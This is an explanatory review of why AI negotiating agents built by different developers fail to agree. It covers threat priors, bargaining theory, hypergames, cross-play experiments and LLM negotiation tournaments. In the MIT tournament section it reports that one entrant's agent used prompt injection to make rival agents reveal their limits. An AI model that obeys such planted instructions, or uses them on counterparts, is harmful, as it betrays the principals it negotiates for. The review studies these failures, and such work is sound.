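Only the last row ends in disaster. The threatener expects the target to pay because it thinks the target will compare an average loss of 30 with a certain loss of 20. The target instead compares 10 with 20 and refuses, but the threatener has already committed itself to carrying out the threat. This can't happen if both agents use the same estimate and know that they do. The target pays if the estimate is above 0.2, and the threatener doesn't make the threat if it is below 0.2.

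A shared estimate does not protect the target from extortion, as the first row shows. The agents also cannot safely reach one by averaging the estimates they each report. The target would want to understate its estimate, because a threatener that expects the target to refuse leaves it alone. Clifton therefore suggests that the companies agree beforehand on how their agents will form such estimates.

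Without an agreement, experience may not bring the estimates together. One obstacle, which Clifton discusses in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, is that several models of another agent may fit the available evidence. For example, a supplier that has threatened to cut off its customers and always got its way has never had to act on the threat. Its record is equally consistent with a supplier that would have carried out the threat and one that would have backed down. Two well-designed agents could read that record and reach different estimates, and more records of the same kind would not show which was right.

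### What private information costs even with a common prior

Some deals fail even when both sides start from the same correct estimates. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a sale in which only the seller knows its cost and only the buyer knows what the item is worth to it. The cost and the value are independent, each can fall anywhere within a known range, and the ranges overlap. They proved that no bargaining procedure can produce a sale in exactly those cases where the buyer's value is higher than the seller's cost. The theorem assumes that both sides bargain in equilibrium, that either can stay away if it expects to lose by taking part, and that no outsider subsidises them.

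Agents can still fail to reach a deal because both sides gain from misstating their costs or values. A seller with a cost of 60 that bargains as if its cost were 65 gets a better price in many deals. It loses only the sales to buyers who value the part at little more than 60, and those sales would have earned it little. Buyers have the same reason to understate their value. When both sides do this, some sales that would have benefited them don't happen.

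Myerson and Satterthwaite work through a case in which the cost and the value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain per meeting would be 1/6. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, give the average gain under the best possible procedure as 9/64, or about 84% of that. That procedure allows a sale only if the value exceeds the cost by at least ¼. For every worthwhile sale to take place, an outsider would have to pay the two sides at least 1/6 per meeting, as much as the sales themselves would yield.

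In one simple procedure that reaches 84%, both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. With costs and values on a scale of 0 to 100, the seller in this equilibrium asks for two thirds of its cost plus 25, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus about 8. For a part that costs the seller 60 and is worth 100 to the buyer, the seller asks 65, the buyer offers 75, and they trade at 70. If the part were worth only 80 to the buyer, the buyer would offer about 62 and the sale would fail, even though the part would be worth 20 more to the buyer than it costs the seller.

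Agents can also miscoordinate under this procedure, because it has other equilibria. In one, each side names 40 whenever a sale at 40 would benefit it, and otherwise names a price that rules out a sale. In another, they do the same with 60. A seller's agent that learned to name 60 and a buyer's agent that learned to name 40 would never trade, whatever the seller's cost and the buyer's value. That loss is in addition to the 16% that private information makes unavoidable here.

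Kang and Vondrák point out that the best procedure requires each side to have correct beliefs about the other, including about the other's beliefs. A fixed price of 50 requires no such beliefs, since each side accepts if the price suits it, and together they still get 75% of the possible gains. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, studies traders who reason only a few steps ahead about each other. If nobody can observe how many steps a trader takes, posted prices, possibly drawn at random, are the only procedures that give every trader a reason to report honestly. For agents with unknown priors, a fixed price could be worth giving up about nine percentage points of the possible gains, at least when costs and values are spread as evenly as they are here.

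Hidden payoffs can also rule out a learning equilibrium. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe two games that look identical to the first player, because its own payoffs are the same in both. The only equilibrium of the first game gives the players payoffs of 1 and 500, and the only equilibrium of the second gives them 6 and 9. In the second game, the second player can act as if they were playing the first, which raises its payoff from 9 to 10 and cuts the first player's from 6 to 1. No pair of algorithms can give both players their equilibrium payoffs in both games without also giving the second player an incentive to pretend.

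### When agents have different games in mind

Clifton notes that differing priors are a special case of a broader problem, which is that agents may disagree about what game they are playing. Two agents with different priors about the seller's cost at least agree that the cost matters and that they are haggling over a price. Suppose instead that the seller's agent treats the buyer's first message as a sealed bid, while the buyer's agent treats it as the start of a negotiation. The buyer's agent opens at 65 and intends to raise its offer to 80, which both companies consider fair. The seller's agent rejects 65 and considers no further offers.

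Game theorists call a situation like this a hypergame. In *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) trace the idea to Bennett's 1977 work. A hypergame is a collection of games, one for each player, describing who that player thinks is involved, what they can each do and what they each want. In the survey's example, one rock-paper-scissors player doesn't know that scissors is an option. That player would sensibly choose paper every time, and an opponent who knew about scissors would keep winning. Bennett and Dando's analysis of the fall of France involves a similar gap between what the two sides thought possible.

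*Hypergames 101* explains that a hypergame can look like an ordinary game to each player, so a player may not know that it is in one. In a first-level hypergame, no player realises that the others see the game differently, while in a second-level hypergame at least one does. If the seller's agent in the example considered that 65 might be only an opening offer, it could ask, and that might clear up the misunderstanding. The misunderstanding would be harder to fix with a common prior, because agents can't assign a probability to a possibility they haven't thought of.

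The survey covers 49 studies that apply hypergames to artificial agents or could be adapted to them, in fields such as cybersecurity and robotics. Most use the theory conceptually, and those that implement it tend to simplify it. Hypergame theory describes this kind of failure clearly, but so far it offers few tested remedies for negotiating agents.

### Is the problem just not knowing one's partner?

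In the comments on Clifton's *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Rohin Shah questioned whether equilibria and priors were the best way to describe the difficulty. Shah saw a simpler underlying problem, which is that an agent's best action depends heavily on its partner, and the agent may not know much about that partner. In Shah's view, neither of Clifton's problems would arise if the agent could accurately predict its partner's behaviour. Shah thought the results should be fairly good even if only one of the two agents could do this. In the threat example, a threatener that knew the target would refuse would not make the threat.

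Shah also argued that both agents could not have a complete picture at once. A's picture of B would have to include B's picture of A, which would include A's picture of B, until A's picture contained itself. Michael Dennis replied that game theorists have a standard way around this, which is to give both agents beliefs about the same set of possible worlds, where each world specifies the facts and what each agent remembers. The agents then need to share the list of possible worlds but not the probabilities they assign to them. Clifton agreed that a common prior would stop the regress, but added that somebody still has to choose it, which is the prior selection problem again.

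They also disagreed about whether the formal theory is useful. Shah worried that it would encourage solutions that rely on perfectly optimal agents and break down with real ones. Shah also found it odd to begin with a rule of thumb, the agreed welfare function, and then assume that everyone optimises perfectly. Dennis was wary of any solution that would fail even with optimal agents, and wanted to get that case right first. Clifton disagreed that the welfare function was a rule of thumb, because what is optimal for one agent depends on what the others do. The companies therefore need a way to choose among equilibria, and a welfare function they all accept provides one.

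Shah's description is more general than Clifton's, covering both hypergames and clumsy agents that are not playing any equilibrium. Clifton's is more useful to a company deciding what to discuss with its counterpart, because "know your partner" does not specify which facts about the partner matter. In the Chicken example, the companies needed to agree on who would swerve first, and in the threat example they needed a shared estimate of how likely a threat was to be real.

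Clifton suggested in the same exchange that the companies could make sure their agents knew such things about each other. Shah replied that companies able to do that might as well deploy a single agent. Dennis thought the companies might only partly succeed, because they could not discuss every situation their agents might meet. Two agents could then know a good deal about each other and still clash. Dennis therefore thought the companies needed both to coordinate in advance and to build agents that cope when coordination fails.

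## What happens in controlled games when separately built agents meet?

Stastny and colleagues tested their argument by training small learning agents in pairs, then matching each agent with a partner from a different pair. Researchers had studied bargaining between learning agents before, but not between agents trained independently. If the argument is right, an agent should cooperate with a new partner when there is one obvious way to cooperate, and often fail when there are several.

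### Two ways to train a cooperative agent

One training method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), does not tell the agent what counts as a fair outcome. An ordinary learning agent adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in whatever direction raises its own payoff, and treats its partner as fixed. A LOLA agent also allows for the fact that its partner is learning. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' parameters and V₁ and V₂ are their expected payoffs, the first agent repeatedly applies this update:

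θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

∇₁ and ∇₂ measure how a quantity changes as θ₁ or θ₂ changes, while δ and η set the step sizes. The term δ∇₁V₁ is ordinary learning. In the last term, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the first agent can alter the direction of its partner's learning, and ∇₂V₁ shows which changes in the partner would benefit the first agent. The first agent therefore drifts towards behaviour that teaches its partner to be helpful. For example, if it cooperates when its partner does, the partner learns that cooperating brings better results.

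The other method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, starts from a welfare function that the developer chooses. Lerer and Peysakhovich designed the original in 2017 with the utilitarian function, and Stastny and colleagues adapted it to accept any other. It works as follows:

1. The developer trains two cooperative policies, one for each side, that together maximise the welfare function.
2. The developer also trains a punishment policy, which pushes the other side's reward as low as possible.
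3. During play, the agent follows its cooperative policy and simulates what a cooperative partner would do at each step. It compares the rewards from the partner's actual move with the rewards from the simulated one.
4. If the comparison suggests that the partner is cheating, the agent switches to punishment for a while. It works out how long to punish by simulating play 20 steps ahead.

Some of these agents used the utilitarian function, while others used an inequity-averse function, which is the same total minus a penalty for any gap between the two sides' recent earnings.

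### Four games and a common score

Two of the four games were social dilemmas, in which each player is tempted to exploit the other but there is only one obvious way to cooperate. In the simpler one, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better in any round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the other, the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The players do best together if each collects only its own colour.

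The other two were asymmetric bargaining problems: a repeated version of the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, and a new version of the Coin Game in which two coins appear at once. In the Coin Game, the players can collect the "Cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the player of the same colour can take the "Disagreement coin". The total payoff is highest if the players always take the Cooperation coin. A rule that also takes equality into account lets the player who gains less from it occasionally take a Disagreement coin.

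| Game | Temptation to exploit the other side | Rival ways to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

To compare results across games without favouring one idea of fairness, Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of agents under every welfare function used in that game and kept the highest score. For a welfare function *w*, the score is

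(*w* of the actual outcome − *w* of failure) / (highest possible *w* − *w* of failure)

Friends who always meet at Bach score 1, because that is the best possible outcome under the utilitarian function, while those who never meet score 0. A high score therefore means a pair did well by some standard, though not necessarily by both agents' standards.

### Cooperation with strangers

In the social dilemmas, agents typically cooperated with partners they had not trained with, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma every LOLA agent did. In the bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when the two agents followed the same welfare function and sharply when they followed different ones.

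Nobody gave the LOLA agents in the Bach or Stravinsky game a norm to follow. Each pair reached a Pareto-optimal outcome in training, but different pairs reached different ones. When the researchers mixed the pairs, some new partners chose different concerts. Two companies could therefore use the same algorithm on the same game, make no decision about fairness, and still release incompatible agents.

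The tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game produced these average scores in cross-play:

| Welfare functions of the two agents | Score |
|---|---|
| Both utilitarian | 0.82 |
| Both inequity-averse | 0.95 |
| One of each | 0.12 |
| One of each, with the roles swapped | 0.92 |

Stastny and colleagues do not explain why one mismatched pairing failed and the other did well, but their account of the game suggests a reason. Suppose the red player gains less from the Cooperation coin. If red's agent is inequity-averse, it will sometimes take a Disagreement coin to catch up. A utilitarian partner expects red to join it on the Cooperation coin every time, so it may treat this as cheating and punish it. The researchers observed tit-for-tat agents punishing moves that served an impartial welfare function. If the roles are swapped, the utilitarian red agent never takes a Disagreement coin, though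 its inequity-averse partner would have tolerated it. The partner therefore has nothing to punish, and the pair collects Cooperation coins.

On this reading, the damage comes mainly from one agent mistaking the disagreement for bad faith. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, the tit-for-tat agents didn't make that mistake, presumably because a player gains nothing by going to a different concert from the other player. But they had no way to respond to the disagreement, so they kept choosing different concerts. Stastny and colleagues later built a version of the agents that checks for a difference in norms before punishing.

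Punishment can also make the loss permanent. For a class of repeated games, Stastny and colleagues prove that two agents, each optimal under its own welfare function, can end up punishing each other forever when they meet. From some point on, each earns no more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, permanently stopped cooperating after a single bad interaction, even if the other player later cooperated.

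The 2021 agents were very small, some of them little more than a table of probabilities, and each knew the other's payoffs exactly. The researchers also discarded training runs of the Bach or Stravinsky game in which agents trained on the utilitarian function learned to meet at Stravinsky instead of Bach. The results therefore show what happens when developers succeed in giving agents different norms, but not how often they would succeed.

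The LOLA results for the asymmetric Coin Game are weaker evidence that incompatible norms cause failure. Nearly all the agents leaned towards the egalitarian outcome, and the researchers used the label "utilitarian" for those slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome. The two groups hardly differed, and mixing them caused little extra failure. The clearest evidence comes from the tit-for-tat agents, whose norms the researchers had set.

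### Language models that guess at a convention

The agents in those experiments had learned only their own game. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about how people coordinate, so it might be able to predict what an unfamiliar partner will do. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with simple games in which both players always receive the same reward. They told each model that its partners would be independently built and asked it to do as well as possible with them.

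In one of the games, Cat and Dog, a wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and makes one move. She can turn on a light that Bob can see, leave it off, remove the wall for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob then guesses the animal, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or stops for a reward of 0.5.

The light earns the players 10 every time if both think that "on" means cat, but loses them 10 every time if Bob thinks it means dog. Removing the wall always leaves them with 5, because it subtracts 5 from the 10 they get when Bob guesses correctly. If *p* is the chance that Bob reads the light as Alice intends, and he always guesses, signalling earns 20*p* − 10 on average. Alice should use the light only if she is more than 75% sure that Bob shares her convention. Nothing in the game suggests a convention, so with a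 stranger she should remove the wall.

Many of the models used the light anyway. In one failed game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that neither convention was inherently preferable, but then chose "on" for cat because the action and the cat both came first. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that "on" was an active warning and so naturally meant dog, and did not consider stopping. Some models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking, turned on the light no matter which animal they saw, which gave Bob no information about the animal. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall when playing Alice and stopped when playing Bob if they saw only a light.

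The wording of the game also affected play, although the rewards stayed the same. GPT models removed the wall more often when the choice was between a red and a blue light instead of between on and off. Other models played differently when given the rules in German translation.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made coordination worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases without this information, but in only about 5% with it, otherwise turning the light on regardless of the animal. The model had no stable convention that its copy would share, so the change did not make sense. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) reports a less consistent effect in a game where players contribute to a common pot. Models told that they were playing themselves often contributed less if their instructions stressed the collective good, and more if the instructions were selfish.

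### Nine games, and programs written in advance

Hayler and colleagues used nine games in their main tests, including crossing a fragile bridge and passing each other in a narrow tunnel. They first tested GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast by pairing each model with copies of itself. In seven of the games, the rate of serious failures ranged from 4% to 53%. Reliable coordination would have kept it close to zero.

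The researchers also asked five models to write programs that would play the games in their place. Each model's program covered both roles, so the researchers could test its two halves together and then pair each half with one from a different program. The second test closely resembles a meeting between agents that two companies built separately. The table gives average rewards for four of the games.

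| Game | Both halves from one program | Halves from two programs by the same model | Halves from programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ten rounds of a similar signalling game | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi, altered version | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

In the ten-round game, players who revealed the answer every time would have earned 50, about twice what programs written by different models earned together. Those programs could have built a shared convention over the rounds, but many started from incompatible assumptions.

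In the card game Tiny Hanabi, one player can use its move to signal to the other which card it holds. Many programs matched moves to cards in alphabetical and numerical order, so that move A meant card 1 and move C meant card 2. In the original game, only the reverse convention earns the full reward, and the programs split between the two. In an altered version where both conventions work equally well, nearly all the programs chose the ordered one.

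In another game, outside the main nine, two reasonable principles led to different choices. One lever gave the highest reward, 1.01, while a big red arrow pointed to another lever. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. The disagreement resembles the one between utilitarian and egalitarian agents, except that here neither agent stood to gain from its own principle being the one they followed.

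### More reasoning and shared instructions

Giving a model more time to reason had mixed effects. In Cat and Dog, the average reward for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini fell from 3.23 with low reasoning effort to 0.86 with high effort. Longer reasoning made the smaller models more likely to invent a shared convention and assume that the partner would follow it. Claude Opus 5 improved, from never removing the wall with low effort to removing it in 74% of cases with high effort. Buying a stronger model may not solve the problem, however. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer and generally more capable than GPT-5.2, removed the wall in only 11% of cases even with high effort.

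A short written statement of principles helped more. Hayler and colleagues call it a coordination-friendly definition, and they assume that independent developers could agree to give the same one to all their agents. Under their handwritten version, an agent should avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. It should check whether another, equivalent signal would have worked as well, or whether two identical players could have swapped roles.

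Four models from different companies played Cat and Dog in all 16 pairings as Alice and Bob, with and without the statement. Without it, the pairs averaged about 3.3. With it, every pair scored exactly 5, because Alice always removed the wall. Showing the models examples of good play from other games was less reliable. Across the nine games, the statement reduced Grok 4.1 Fast's failures in six and GPT-5.2's in five. It helped less with programs written in advance, which often followed the principle but overlooked unusual situations.

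The statement also made agents too cautious. In the ten-round signalling game, GPT-5.2 had averaged about 83 with a copy of itself. With the statement it scored exactly 50, because it revealed the answer in every round and never built a convention. At the fragile bridge, in some pairs, each agent waited for the other to step on first.

Hayler and colleagues then had a language model draft and revise statements, keeping those that scored well. The best was about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten one and told agents to prefer actions that would still make sense if the partner interpreted the situation in any of several plausible ways. In live play, Grok 4.1 Fast did better with this statement than with the handwritten one, even though the new statement had been written for programs.

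### From shared interests to conflicting ones

Negotiating agents need to recognise that a partner may not share their conventions, and Cat and Dog isolates this skill. The seller's agent that mistook an opening offer for a sealed bid lacked it. Failures in such a simple game suggest that agents may also fail in harder ones, because the models knew the rules and had no reason to mislead each other.

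The game does not test whether an agent would give way, because neither player cares which convention they use. A single message, "on means cat", would settle it. In the sale of the machine part, if the buyer's agent says it will pay no more than 75, the seller's agent learns why they disagree but has no reason to accept. The game's safe option, removing the wall, does not carry over to the sale either. Removing the wall reduces both players' payoffs equally, whereas a buyer that reveals that the part is worth 100 to it gives the seller a reason to demand 99.

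The statement of principles would probably help less in bargaining, for a similar reason. Under it, agents should drop a convention if an equivalent one would work as well. But utilitarian and egalitarian rules are not equivalent, and there is an argument for each, so an agent could follow the statement and still insist on its own rule.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) used a game called the Bargaining Table, in which the players' interests conflict. Two players each have a square on a nine-by-nine board scattered with discs of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to themselves or the other player. If they agree on who gets a disc, that player receives its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

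On one board, the discs are worth 12 in total. The players get 6 each if both assign each disc to the nearer square, but lose 2.4 each if both claim everything. Any full agreement is an equilibrium, even one that gives all the discs to one player, so this is a bargaining problem in Stastny and colleagues' sense.

The researchers compared several ways of playing against the recorded choices of university students. These are total payoffs over ten boards, on which the discs were worth 104 altogether:

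| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Students | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Language model | Students | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Always picks the nearer square | Students | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Claims every disc | Students | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Claims every disc | Claims every disc | −20.8 | −20.8 | −41.6 |

The language model came close to following the rule of giving each disc to the nearer player, and both sides did better than when students played each other. The students averaged 18.8 when the first player was the smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-oss and 32.0 when it was the larger version, while the model earned about 28.5 either way. The larger version earned slightly less, 27.3, when told to maximise its own payoff. Extra reasoning did not raise payoffs.

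These results are encouraging, but they do not show what two models would do together. The students' choices were fixed in advance, and players can infer a fair division from the board, which they could not do in most negotiations over price or liability.

The table also shows how testing an agent only against people could mislead a company. An agent that claims every disc earns more against the students than one that divides the discs fairly, because the students often give in. A company relying on this evidence would choose the greedy agent, and if its counterpart did the same, each would lose 20.8.

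### Do models from different companies share conventions?

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, which might give them the same habits. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested 16 models and a group of people on open-ended questions such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. When matching answers earned a reward, two copies of the same model matched 72% of the time and two people 31%. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies but more often than people.

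Aharon and colleagues also found that models from one family coordinated better than mixed groups. In one question, players had to pick the same prize from a list of champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy and nothing. Most people chose money, and two people picked at random would have matched about 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and would have matched about 54% of the time.

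Different models can use human meanings as a shared convention. Hayler and colleagues used a game in which one player shows a card to hint at which of the other player's cards is the target. Models from four companies, paired with one another, nearly always understood hints that relied on similarity or on ruling out the obvious alternatives. In Cat and Dog, the ordinary meanings of the words don't indicate whether cat goes with "on" or "off". Some programs matched cat with "on" because cat comes before dog alphabetically, while others treated "off" as zero and matched cat with "off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

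Similarity can also be a disadvantage if players need to act differently. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded players for giving different answers, copies of a model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Hayler and colleagues cite a video of two Waymo self-driving cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. Two copies of a negotiating model could similarly both wait for an offer, or both hold out for the larger share.

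Unlike Hayler and colleagues, Ballestero and colleagues found that telling models they were facing a copy had little average effect on results. The tasks may explain the difference. Two models that would both name Paris anyway don't need to be told who their partner is, but in Cat and Dog the information encouraged GPT-5.2 to rely on a convention it did not have.

Models can share conventions and still differ in their attitudes to cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Their scores in coordination games were fairly close, from 0.62 to 0.85, but their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of this variation than its size, reasoning ability or generation.

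The models differed less in a simple bargaining game, in which each player demands a share of a sum and both get nothing if the demands total more than 100%. When different models met, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%, so most pairs of typical demands would total no more than 100%. But two agents that each demand 35% leave 30% unclaimed. The game has an obvious equal split, so it does not test what happens when two defensible rules give different answers.

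An agent's behaviour can also change when its developer updates the underlying model. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models. Two companies' agents that had worked well together could stop doing so after one company upgraded its model.

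## How efficiently do AI negotiators built by different people bargain today?

Language models negotiating realistic contracts usually reach a deal, but they often miss part of what the two sides could have gained. The size of the loss depends heavily on which models are negotiating, how many terms they have to settle and what instructions their owners give them. Researchers have rarely measured how much worse an agent does with a partner from another company. In the clearest measurement so far, the extra loss was a few percentage points.

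Bargaining efficiency can be measured by the share of negotiations that close, the share of the possible surplus that the two sides realise, and how they divide it. In the sale of the machine part, a contract for slow delivery at 80 closes the negotiation and splits the gain equally, but it realises only 40 of a possible 60.

### Tournaments between independently built agents

Researchers have held the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), the longest-running test of this kind, every year since 2010. Teams submit programs that bargain with one another under published rules. The 2026 leagues included a general one and one set in a supply chain, and the organisers expect to run the same leagues in Kyoto in August 2027.

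In February 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a much larger tournament online, this one for language models. MIT Sloan (2026), the university's business school, announced the published results in June 2026. According to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, entrants came from more than 40 countries and their agents held more than 180,000 negotiations. Each entrant wrote instructions for an agent, and every agent ran on the same small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles.

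| Exercise | Agents | Negotiations | Share that closed | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a used table (first round) | 254 | 64,262 | 75% | 9% to 96% |
| Price of a used chair | 197 | 38,612 | 68% | 40% to 86% |
| Employment contract | 197 | 38,612 | 69% | 44% to 84% |
| Rental contract | 197 | 38,612 | 63% | 39% to 87% |

In the chair exercise, the buyer could get a similar chair from a shop for $120, and the seller could sell to the shop for $40. Any price in between left both better off, and a deal gained them $80 in total. On average the two sides gained only about $55 together, because almost a third of the negotiations failed.

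In the employment and rental exercises, the agents negotiated several terms, and each side scored 500 points if talks failed. When they reached a deal, the two sides together scored about 4,300 points in the employment exercise and about 5,500 in the rental one. These totals varied little from deal to deal, so the joint score depended mainly on whether the agents reached a deal.

Walsh reports that warm, empathetic agents generally did better than the ruthless ones many entrants had expected to win, because they were more likely to keep the other side talking. The researchers had a language model score each set of instructions for warmth from 0 to 100. In the rental exercise, scoring ten points higher for warmth was associated with earning almost 18 fewer points per completed deal, but about 45 more points per negotiation when failed talks were included.

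After the first round of the competition, the organisers told entrants how their agents had done. Those who entered again nevertheless made their agents less warm and more dominant on average.

The agent with the best all-round results worked through its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before making offers. Another agent claimed a large share by using prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a message for the model reading it to follow. This got other agents to reveal what they were prepared to offer. The tactic exploits a weakness of language models and probably would not work on a person.

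### Deals that waste part of the surplus

Negotiators can close most of their deals and still lose a lot of value when a contract has several terms. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated transactions that includes apartment rentals, taxi rides and online shopping. Buyers and sellers settle a price along with terms such as the length of a lease or the speed of delivery, and neither knows how much the other values each term. In each test, the same model played both sides.

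Only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model. But the signed contracts realised, on average, only 57% to 67% of the largest possible joint gain. Liu and colleagues also measured how often contracts came close to the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, at 21.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a rate of 14.5%. No model produced contracts that were both close to the frontier and reasonably balanced more than 8.9% of the time.

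These agents made the same mistake as in the fast-delivery example, but on a larger scale. To increase the joint gain, they have to find out which side cares more about each term, give that side what it wants, and adjust the price to compensate the other.

Part of the shortfall comes from the test's design. Most of the tasks involve several buyers or sellers, and Liu and colleagues compare each result with the best deal that any buyer and seller could have made, so an agent can lose points by choosing the wrong partner. But in tasks with one buyer and one seller, the models still averaged only 36.4 on a scale of 0 to 100 that rewards large, balanced and quick deals, compared with 30.7 in the larger markets.

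Agents do much better when they have less to discover. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on negotiating a wholesale order. Each unit cost the seller 30 and sold in the shop for 60. The two sides had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high, at around 80 units, or low, at around 40. In 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model, 98.9% ended in a deal, and the agents earned 95.4% of the largest possible profit.

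Quantity is the only term in this contract that affects joint profit, and both agents know how to calculate it for a given level of demand. In AgenticPay, the best contract depends on several private preferences. That difference probably explains more of the gap between 95% and roughly 60% than the choice of models does, since GPT-5.4 is newer than any of the OpenAI models Liang and Xu tested.

### Who gets the better terms

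In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents trade real belongings for 69 of its employees in a week-long online marketplace (*Project Deal*, 2026). Each employee received a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then traded without asking for approval. They made 186 deals from more than 500 listings, worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic did not estimate the possible surplus, so it is unclear how many of the unsold items were missed deals and how many were things nobody wanted.

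Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. When the same item sold in both versions, Opus got $3.64 more for it than Haiku, in a market where the median price was $12. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

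The employees hardly noticed a difference between deals made by Opus and deals made by Haiku. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant a balanced deal. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

The stronger model does not always get the larger share of the surplus when the agents come from different companies. Liang and Xu found that GPT-5.2 did better than the smaller GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller. But Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a highly capable model, kept only 27% of the surplus on average when it sold to models from OpenAI and Google.

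The division also depended on how patient each agent was supposed to be. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each side would lose with every extra round. In theory, the side that loses less by waiting should get much more. When the seller was patient and the buyer impatient, the buyer should have received about 13% of the surplus but got 40%. When the buyer was patient and the seller impatient, the buyer should have received 91% but got 71%. All nine models split the surplus more equally than theory predicts, which could make it easier for agents built by different people to agree.

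### Fair and aggressive instructions

In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) varied the agents' instructions but not the model. Two copies of Google's small Gemma 3 12B bargained over road space, one representing self-driving vehicles and the other human drivers. In each of up to five rounds, both claimed a share of the road. They reached an agreement if their claims totaled no more than the whole road, and any unclaimed space went unused.

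Some agents had instructions to get as much road as possible, even at the other side's expense. Others had instructions to find a division that was fair to both. These are the results when the agents also received general information about traffic and safety:

| Instructions | Agreements in 135 trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 43 | 32% |
| Only the human drivers' agent fair | 74 | 55% |
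| Only the self-driving vehicles' agent fair | 113 | 84% |
| Both fair | 134 | 99% |

Pairs of fair agents agreed almost every time, usually in the first round, but they often claimed too little and used nearly all the road in only 73% of trials. Pairs of aggressive agents agreed in only 43 of 135 trials. They used nearly all the road in 42 of those 43, so they negotiated an efficient division in 31% of all trials, less than half as often as the fair pairs.

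If negotiations break down in this game, a default rule divides the whole road in proportion to traffic, so no road space is wasted. But Zhou and colleagues reduce the value of a settlement by 10% for each extra round, so the default is worth about a third less than the same division agreed immediately.

Aggressive agents agreed in only 1 of 15 trials when the two groups had equal traffic, compared with 42 of 120 when traffic was unequal. An agent told to take as much as possible has no reason to stop at half, even when an equal split seems the obvious focal point. And since neither group was smaller, neither agent could be expected to yield on that basis. Fifteen trials are too few to establish the pattern firmly.

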